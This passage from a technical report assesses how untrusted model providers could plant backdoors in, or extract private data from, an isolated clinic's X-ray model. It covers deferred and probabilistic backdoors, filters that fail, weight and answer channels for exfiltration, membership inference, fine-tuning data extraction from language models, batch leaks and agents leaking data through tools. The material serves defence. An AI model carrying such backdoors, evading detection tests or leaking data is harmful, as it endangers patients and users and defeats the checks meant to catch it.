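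If one neuron activates the backdoor, the chance of at least one activation in n inputs is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n.

This gives 39% for 500 inputs and 92% for 2,500. In tests on small photographs, Salem and colleagues measured about 46% and 92%, and accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. However, the attacker cannot easily choose which input will get the wrong answer. An attacker could predict which one by fixing the random numbers in advance and counting the queries, but an isolated provider cannot count the clinic's X-rays.

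### Training by the user

*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) describes a deferred backdoor, which stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. The provider first trains an ordinary backdoor, then retrains some of the network's layers to give the right answer even when the trigger is present, leaving the others unchanged. The retrained layers barely cancel the backdoor's effect. When the user fine-tunes the model on clean data, the balance between the layers changes and the backdoor starts working again.

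Shin and Park tested three types of network with two kinds of trigger on small photographs. Before fine-tuning, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time in every case. Afterwards it worked between 49% and 94% of the time, and accuracy on images without the trigger was about 90% or more. But in some tests that fine-tuned more of the layers, the trigger's success rate stayed below 10%.

Before fine-tuning, a tester could have the exact trigger and still see nothing wrong. The dormant backdoor by Fu and colleagues has the same advantage, but it requires the attacker to change the weights after delivery, whereas here the user changes them by fine-tuning inside the isolated environment. Once the backdoor is active, someone still has to get the trigger into an input by one of the other routes.

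Many organisations could activate such a backdoor by fine-tuning, since 48.1% of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned models from third parties. The clinic would not, because it runs the model as delivered. A deferred backdoor is most useful against an organisation that has an expert inspect the model at delivery but not after each later round of training.

### One chosen patient, or patients in general

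Suppose the provider wants the model to label one particular patient's urgent scan "routine". The chance of success is

r × b × (1 − c),

where r is the chance that the trigger gets into that scan, b is the chance that the model then gives the wrong label, and c is the chance that a person corrects the mistake in time.

Isolation makes r small. The provider has to know that the patient will visit this clinic and that the clinic uses this model. The trigger then has to be in the right image on the right day, which requires an accomplice, an altered disc or an object on the patient's body. If the clinic blocks all these routes, r is close to zero, however good the backdoor is.

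A provider that is shut out could try using a particular patient as the trigger. Ten of the 32 backdoor papers in Grosse and colleagues' comparison cover attacks that make the model misclassify a few specific, unaltered inputs. A provider with an old X-ray of the patient could train the model to misread it. But the next scan would show the patient in a slightly different position and perhaps with a new illness, so the attack might not work on it.

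Now suppose the provider only wants the model to be unreliable and doesn't care who suffers. The expected number of uncorrected mistakes is

N × q × b × (1 − c),

where N is the number of urgent scans in a year and q is the fraction that contain the trigger by chance. The provider can choose a natural trigger before delivery and never needs to contact the clinic, so r does not appear in the formula.

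At 50 X-rays a day, the clinic takes about 18,250 a year. If a tenth are urgent, N is about 1,800. A trigger that occurs naturally in one X-ray in 200 would affect about nine urgent X-rays a year. The clinic's accuracy test includes 30 urgent X-rays, and there is an 86% chance that none of them contains the trigger. Even without a backdoor, a model that misses 5% of urgent cases would miss about 90 a year, so probably nobody would notice nine more.

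The accuracy test limits general harm but gives almost no protection to one chosen patient. To cause more mistakes, a provider has to choose a more common trigger or make the model worse at everything, and either will eventually show up in the clinic's figures. If the clinic requires 90% accuracy when an honestly trained model would reach 95%, a provider can add about 900 mistakes a year and still pass.

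The two attacks also suit different motives. Someone with a grudge or something to gain might want one patient's scan misread. Making the model generally unreliable earns the provider nothing directly, and an isolated provider never learns whether it worked. A thief is therefore unlikely to choose this attack, but someone who wants to discredit a technology or harm people at random might. Such an attacker can also publish one model and affect every clinic that installs it.

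A provider can also target a group of users. If the trigger is a mark that one make of scanner leaves on its images, the model will fail at every clinic that uses that make. The provider has to know about the mark before delivering the model, but doesn't need access or have to time the attack afterwards.

### What input filtering can do

A filter can alter each image slightly before the model reads it, in the hope of destroying the trigger. Khan and colleagues tried four such filters on two medical models that contained their backdoor. These are the results for the COVID-19 X-rays:

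| Filter | MedCLIP: trigger works | MedCLIP: clean accuracy | BioMedCLIP: trigger works | BioMedCLIP: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 81.3% | 100% | 84.1% |
| Blurring | 59.9% | 82.0% | 91.4% | 81.9% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 55.1% | 79.6% | 88.4% | 73.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 52.2% | 78.9% | 97.3% | 84.9% |
| Pixel deflection | 63.8% | 66.2% | 56.8% | 49.1% |

No filter stopped the attack. The only one that greatly weakened it in BioMedCLIP also reduced clean accuracy from 84.1% to 49.1%, which would make the model useless. The clinic also couldn't measure how well a filter worked, because it doesn't know the trigger.

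Khan and colleagues had more success with a repair for models that a provider has adapted by training only a prompt, which is a small set of text settings. The user has to train a new prompt to replace the provider's, which is assumed to contain the backdoor. The repair reduced the trigger's success rate to 5.1% in MedCLIP but only to 54.4% in BioMedCLIP, with little effect on clean accuracy in either.

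Other filters look for inputs that contain a trigger. STRIP blends each new image with several clean ones and raises an alarm if the model keeps giving the same answer, since a strong trigger should still work after blending. When Wenger and colleagues set it to flag 5% of clean images, it caught only 11% to 41% of images with a physical trigger, depending on the object used. At the clinic, that setting would mean two or three false alarms a day.

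ONION, a text filter, removes words that look out of place. Its strictest setting reduced the success rate of Wen and colleagues' length-based backdoor only from 100% to 90.5%, and it did so by making some texts too short to activate the backdoor. A tester who suspected such a trigger could look for it by giving the model similar texts of different lengths.

The clinic would do better to control where images come from. It can send outside scans straight to a doctor and let the model read only images from the clinic's own machine. This closes the route through patients' discs, and nobody has to recognise a trigger, though it gives the doctor some extra work. It does not stop attacks that rely on physical objects, accomplices or natural triggers.

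### What a second reading can do

A doctor who looks at the same X-ray can correct the model's mistake without knowing that a backdoor exists, because the faint noise that changes the model's answer does not hide the shadow on the lung. If the doctor catches 90% of wrongly labelled urgent scans in time, then c is 0.9 and the nine affected scans a year fall to about one. The chance of a successful attack on a chosen patient also falls by a factor of ten.

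The benefit depends on how the clinic uses the model. If a doctor eventually reads every X-ray and the model only decides the order, a wrong label causes a delay, which might be harmless if the doctor reads the routine scans the same afternoon but serious if the doctor takes two weeks to reach them. If nobody reads the scans labelled "routine", a wrong label leads to a missed diagnosis.

The doctor should also form an opinion before seeing the model's label, because someone who expects a healthy lung may look less carefully. This takes more of the doctor's time, and the clinic bought the model to save that time.

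Reading a random sample of the routine scans takes less work but protects much less. If a doctor checks 5% of them, there is a 95% chance that the doctor won't see the scan in an attack on one chosen patient. Over a year, there is about a 37% chance that the sample includes at least one of the nine scans affected by the natural trigger. The doctor would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, since the same sample would contain four or five of those.

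Some uses leave no chance to review the model's output before it takes effect. A robot whose backdoor is triggered by an upside-down cup may move before anyone can intervene, and a bank that approves small loans automatically has no one to check them. The user then has to control the inputs or limit what the model can do without a person's approval.

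## Can data leave through the model's own answers?

A model's answers can leak private data if the model has processed that data and somebody outside the organisation sees the answers or gets a copy of the model. Even a strict firewall has to let the answers out. A user can prevent the leak by keeping private data away from the model, or by making sure that no outsider sees its answers or gets a copy of it.

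The clinic's X-ray model reads patients' images every day, so it meets the first condition. It does not meet the second as long as only staff see the labels and the model stays on the server. The clinic could change that by quoting results in letters to insurers, giving a copy of the model to a neighbouring clinic, or selling the old server with the disk still in it.

### Training data and daily inputs

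What an outsider can learn depends on whether the model processed the data in training or in daily use. A finished model computes y = F(x; Θ) from the input x and the weights Θ, which daily use leaves unchanged. For two patients in a row, the answers are

y₁ = F(x₁; Θ) and y₂ = F(x₂; Θ).

The first patient's image, x₁, does not appear in the second formula, so someone who reads only the second answer learns nothing from it about the first patient, whatever backdoor the weights contain.

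The second answer can still reveal too much about the second patient. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.8317 for "urgent". The first two digits might be the model's actual estimate, while the last two encode some other feature of the same image. An insurer working with the provider could then learn more from the score than the clinic meant to share.

Training is different because it changes the weights. If an organisation fine-tunes a downloaded model on training data D, the new weights Θ′ depend on D, so every later answer F(x; Θ′) can carry information about anyone in D to whoever reads it. The clinic runs its model as delivered, so its patients' records never get into the weights.

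The formula describes only the model, but the software around it can supply the memory it lacks. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that the model keeps no state of its own but can take in stored state as an input and pass it on as an output. A chat program relies on this when it adds earlier messages to each new request. If the program mixes up two users' conversations, or lets the model search a store of everybody's documents, one person's data can appear in another's answer. Custom code from the provider could also save images and feed them back to the model later. If the clinic keeps its daily images for future fine-tuning, they become training data.

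### Training code that hides data in the model

In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) considered a user who has private data but does not know how to train a model. The user runs a provider's training code in an isolated environment, then erases everything except the finished model, so the provider sees neither the data nor the training. The user accepts the model if it is accurate on a held-out test set and not much more accurate on the training data, then either publishes it or lets outsiders query it.

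If the user publishes the weights, the provider's code can hide data in bits of the weights that the model does not need. Each weight has 32 bits, and Song and colleagues found that they could usually overwrite about the last 20 without much loss of accuracy. Their code trained the model normally, then compressed and encrypted some of the training data and wrote it into the spare bits. One classifier, which sorted newsgroup posts by topic, had 2.6 million weights with 22 spare bits each, or about 7 megabytes in total. That was enough to hold 70% of the training documents, and accuracy changed by at most 0.11 percentage points.

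Rounding the weights before publication should destroy this hidden copy, but it would not destroy one stored in the signs of the weights, another method tested. For this method, the training code adds a term to the loss function that pushes each weight towards a positive or negative value, according to the secret. The term resembles an ordinary regulariser, which programmers often add to keep weights small. Song and colleagues used this method to hide 25 photographs of faces in a network that classified faces by gender. At the strongest setting, the recovered pixels were wrong by an average of 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the network was as accurate as before.

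The provider has a harder task if it can only query the model and see the label. The code then adds artificial images to the training data, with labels that encode the secret, and the network memorises them. The provider later generates the same images, submits them and reads the labels. A gender classifier with two labels reveals one bit per query. Storing each pixel as one of 16 shades takes four bits, so a face of 50 by 50 pixels takes 10,000 queries. With 170,000 artificial images, Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognisable faces, and accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.9%.

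Seventeen faces are a tiny share of the 57,000 training images, but Song and colleagues point out that recovering even one medical image would be a serious breach. Anyone who looked at the server's log would see 170,000 very strange queries. Training also processed about four times as many images as usual, so it probably took about four times as long, but a non-expert would have no normal training time to compare it with.

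### Weights that trap fine-tuning data

A provider can also attack through the weights of a pre-trained model, without supplying training code. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, changed these weights so that ordinary fine-tuning would copy individual training examples into them.

The basic component is a neuron with the output h = max(0, w·x + b), which they call a data trap. The provider chooses w and b so that very few inputs make h positive. When a training example x̂ does so, the next training step changes the neuron's weights and offset by

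Δw = −ηg·x̂ and Δb = −ηg,

where η is the step size and g measures how strongly the neuron's output affects the model's error. The provider knows the original values of w and b. If it later gets the fine-tuned weights, it can calculate both changes and recover the example as x̂ = Δw/Δb.

To keep later examples from overwriting the first one, the provider makes g so large that the first update pushes the neuron's output to zero for every later input. This shuts the trap for the rest of training. With C possible labels, the trap shuts with probability of about 1 − 1/C, which is 99% for a model with 100 labels but only 50% for a model with two, like the clinic's. In large networks, a trap that fails to shut can ruin the whole model, so Feng and Tramèr mostly used fewer traps than labels.

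Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from widely used image and text models. Some recovered sentences were perfect, and others had a few stray words at the end. The traps took up part of each model and made it less accurate, but they suggest that a provider could make up for this by starting with a larger model. They tested the attack on users who fine-tune all the weights, not on those who train only an adapter.

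This form of the attack needs the fine-tuned weights. Without them, the researchers recovered a captured image from a small, simple network using fewer than 10,000 queries, assuming the server would accept any number as a pixel value. They describe this only as a step towards extracting data from deployed models.

The study also casts doubt on a common defence, differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise. Including one person's record then changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about e^ε. A small ε gives strong protection but usually makes the model less accurate. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the guarantee alone offers very little protection. Many developers still accept a large ε because they assume that real attacks leak far less than the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr built a backdoored model whose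 measured leakage came close to that limit, even though the attacker could only query the finished model. They conclude that a large ε is unsafe when the user does not trust the model's provider.

### Was this patient in the training data?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This may be enough to do harm, even if the outsider never recovers the record itself. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain cancer, knowing that a person's scan was used reveals the diagnosis.

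Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, designed a membership inference attack against non-expert users. As in the 2017 study, the provider supplies the training code, cannot observe the training, and can only query the finished model. Chen and Pattabiraman assume that the user does not inspect the code, and cite the survey by Liu and colleagues as support. The user does measure accuracy and may run a standard privacy test.

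For every training image, the malicious code generates a companion image of random noise and trains the model to memorise it. The noise comes from a cryptographic hash of the original, so anyone with the same image and the code can generate the same companion. To test whether a scan was in the training data, the provider submits the scan's companion and checks how confidently the model recognises it. The code also adds a separate component to the model to process the companions, because mixing them with real images would reduce accuracy and make the attack less reliable.

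Chen and Pattabiraman tested the attack on five image collections, including one of colorectal cancer tissue. When set to mistake only one in 1,000 outside images for training images, the attack correctly identified more than 99% of the training images on average. The standard attack identified about 13% in models trained with honest code. The new attack reduced the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

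The standard privacy test, which submits the original images, did not reveal the problem because the tampered models responded to them much as untampered models did. However, the provider needs an exact copy of the scan in question, since changing one pixel would change the hash. A former hospital employee or another clinic that treated the patient might have one, but an anonymous stranger usually would not.

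### Fine-tuning data from language models

Companies often fine-tune an open language model on their own questions and answers, then offer the result to customers. The provider of the original model can become one of those customers. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the provider could then extract the company's questions using ordinary queries.

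Before publishing the model, the provider trains it to respond to a particular instruction by repeating a question from its training data that begins with a given word. At this stage the model can repeat only the provider's own questions. After the company fine-tunes it, the same instruction makes it repeat the company's questions. The provider does not know how those questions begin, but can try common opening words.

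The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, on two collections of 5,000 examples. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word when the provider had to guess their opening words, and up to 94.9% when it knew them all. The backdoor did not reduce the models' scores on general tests. The provider drew 2,000 answers for each opening word it considered likely, so trying 50 words would take up to 100,000 answers. A company that limited each customer's requests could make this much slower. The provider also has to separate real questions from invented ones, and the share of invented text grew as it tried more words.

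A company could look for this backdoor by asking the model to repeat its training data. Zhang and colleagues evaded this test by using a meaningless phrase as the instruction. In one 7-billion-weight model, that phrase recovered 35.9% of the questions. A plainly worded request recovered 6.2%, hardly more than the 4.6% it recovered from a model without the backdoor. More fine-tuning sometimes helped the attacker. Differential privacy reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful.

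The attack works because some popular training software trains the model by default to predict the questions as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should remove much of the danger, but a non-expert is unlikely to know this setting exists.

### How much can an answer carry?

If a model can give m different answers, one answer can carry at most log₂ m bits, and n answers can carry at most n × log₂ m bits. A ten-label classifier can therefore carry at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per answer. A megabyte is 8 million bits, so sending one through this classifier takes at least 8,000,000 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 2.4 million answers.

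A language model has far more possible answers. If its vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, each token can carry about 16.6 bits, so a 500-token reply can carry about 8,300 bits. The table below compares several kinds of output.

| Output | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for one megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| One of two labels | 1 | 8 million |
| One of ten labels | 3.3 | 2.4 million |
| A score between 0 and 1, to four decimal places | 13.3 | 600,000 |
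| A reply of 500 tokens | 8,300 | 960 |
| An image of 128 by 128 pixels in 256 shades | 131,000 | 61 |

Real attacks fall short of these upper limits. Song and colleagues used two bits per answer with ten labels. With more than 500 labels, the limit is about nine bits, but they used four because training failed when they tried to store more.

The model's everyday answers carry even less, because they also have to be useful. If a two-label model used every label to encode a secret, its accuracy would be no better than chance. A model that changes at most 5% of its labels can send at most about 0.29 bits per answer, or 14 bits a day if it reads 50 X-rays a day.

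Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, show how much it helps an attacker when each of a model's answers contains more values. They assume that the attacker can tamper with the training code or data and can later query the model. During training, the model learns to respond to a set of artificial patterns, which work like page numbers, by outputting one piece of a stored image for each pattern. The attacker reads each piece from the model's scores for all the labels, treating each score as the brightness of one pixel.

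A face classifier with 400 labels could return a patch of 20 by 20 pixels in each answer. A colour photograph of 120 by 120 pixels has 43,200 brightness values, so retrieving one took 108 answers. Song and colleagues needed 10,000 answers for a smaller black-and-white face because they saw only one of two labels each time. Luzon and colleagues also tested a model that marks regions of brain scans and outputs a whole image. They stored the entire training set of about 3,000 scans in the model, and its performance fell by about 4%.

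Performance fell more for classifiers. One classifier's accuracy dropped from 71.4% to 62.2% after it memorised 5,000 small photographs. The artificial patterns also look nothing like normal images, and a simple check of the inputs can detect them, but Luzon and colleagues expect later attacks to disguise them better.

If the clinic ever fine-tuned its X-ray model and let outsiders use it, showing them only the label would be much safer. An uncompressed X-ray of a million pixels, with 256 shades, is about a megabyte. At one bit per answer and 50 answers a day, leaking that image would take more than 400 years. The clinic would lose little by removing or rounding the scores if the doctor only needs to know which image to read first. A brain-scan model is useless if its output image is hidden, so its user has to control who sees that image.

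Narrow outputs protect large files much better than small facts. A 20-letter name fits into about 94 bits, and recording whether a patient has a certain disease takes only one. Showing only labels should make the membership attack harder, since it relies on small differences in the model's confidence, but the attack is still possible.

Having fewer outside readers lowers n, the number of answers outsiders see, and the chance that one of those readers is working with the provider. If outsiders see 20 labels a year from a two-label model, at most 20 bits a year can leave through those labels. If they see none, nothing can leave this way, however much the model has memorised. Most of these attacks also require the outsider to choose the inputs. An insurer that only receives the clinic's letters cannot submit thousands of artificial images, so it would find extracting training data far harder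 than a customer with an account would.

### Users in the same batch

Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's input. Küchler and colleagues built backdoors that break this rule in language models by changing the architecture. The attacker sends a request containing a trigger, and if another user's request is in the same batch, the model copies that user's answer into the attacker's reply. The attack can work without changing the weights or storing anything between batches.

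The same method can also replace the other user's answer with one the attacker has chosen. Copying always works once the trigger is active, because it is a fixed operation in the model. It does not reveal the other user's question, so the researchers changed the model's internal calculations to make it repeat the question before answering. With the best choice of layer, three language models repeated the question in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% without the attack.

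The attacker usually cannot choose whose request shares a batch with their own, so targeting one person is hard. An attacker who is willing to take anyone's data can keep sending requests and wait.

Küchler and colleagues put their backdoors into ONNX files. A file that runs no malicious code when it loads can still describe an architecture that mixes up users' data, so a safe file format does not prevent this attack.

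The proposed defence is an information-flow check, which examines the architecture before anyone uses the model. It gives each user in the batch a number and follows the numbers through every calculation. For each value, the checker records only the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data could have affected it. A value that depends only on user 3 has the pair (3, 3). If the model combines it with a value from user 7, the result gets (3, 7), which means that data from more than one user have mixed. The model passes if every part of the output depends only on the right user's data.

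Küchler and colleagues ran the check on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, proving that 361 were free of such leaks and finding leaks in 269. The leaks appeared accidental. A step that rounds numbers to save memory set its scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, so one user's input could slightly affect another's answer. They say this may be hard to exploit.

The remaining 1,050 files got neither result. The checker needs a rule for every operation in the model, and all data sizes must be fixed in advance. A proof also covers only the input size checked, so a backdoor could still respond to another size, and it does not rule out information leaking through timing. The check took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models, which is reasonable for a hub or a company with technical staff.

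A small organisation can avoid the problem by processing one request at a time. This would slow down a busy public service, but at 50 X-rays a day the clinic would hardly notice the delay. Batching also poses little risk to the clinic while all its users are its own staff. The risk would be greater if several clinics shared a server, because people outside each clinic could then read its answers.

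### Agents with tools

A model that only produces answers relies on someone else to send them anywhere, but an agent can also use tools, such as web search, that contact other computers. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, found that backdoored agents can send users' private data to an outsider through tools the agents have permission to use. Neither of the protections above helps much against this, because the agent can write long messages and does not need an outsider to read its normal answers. A deployment whose model can contact outside services is not isolated, even if it runs on the organisation's own server and the firewall blocks everything else.
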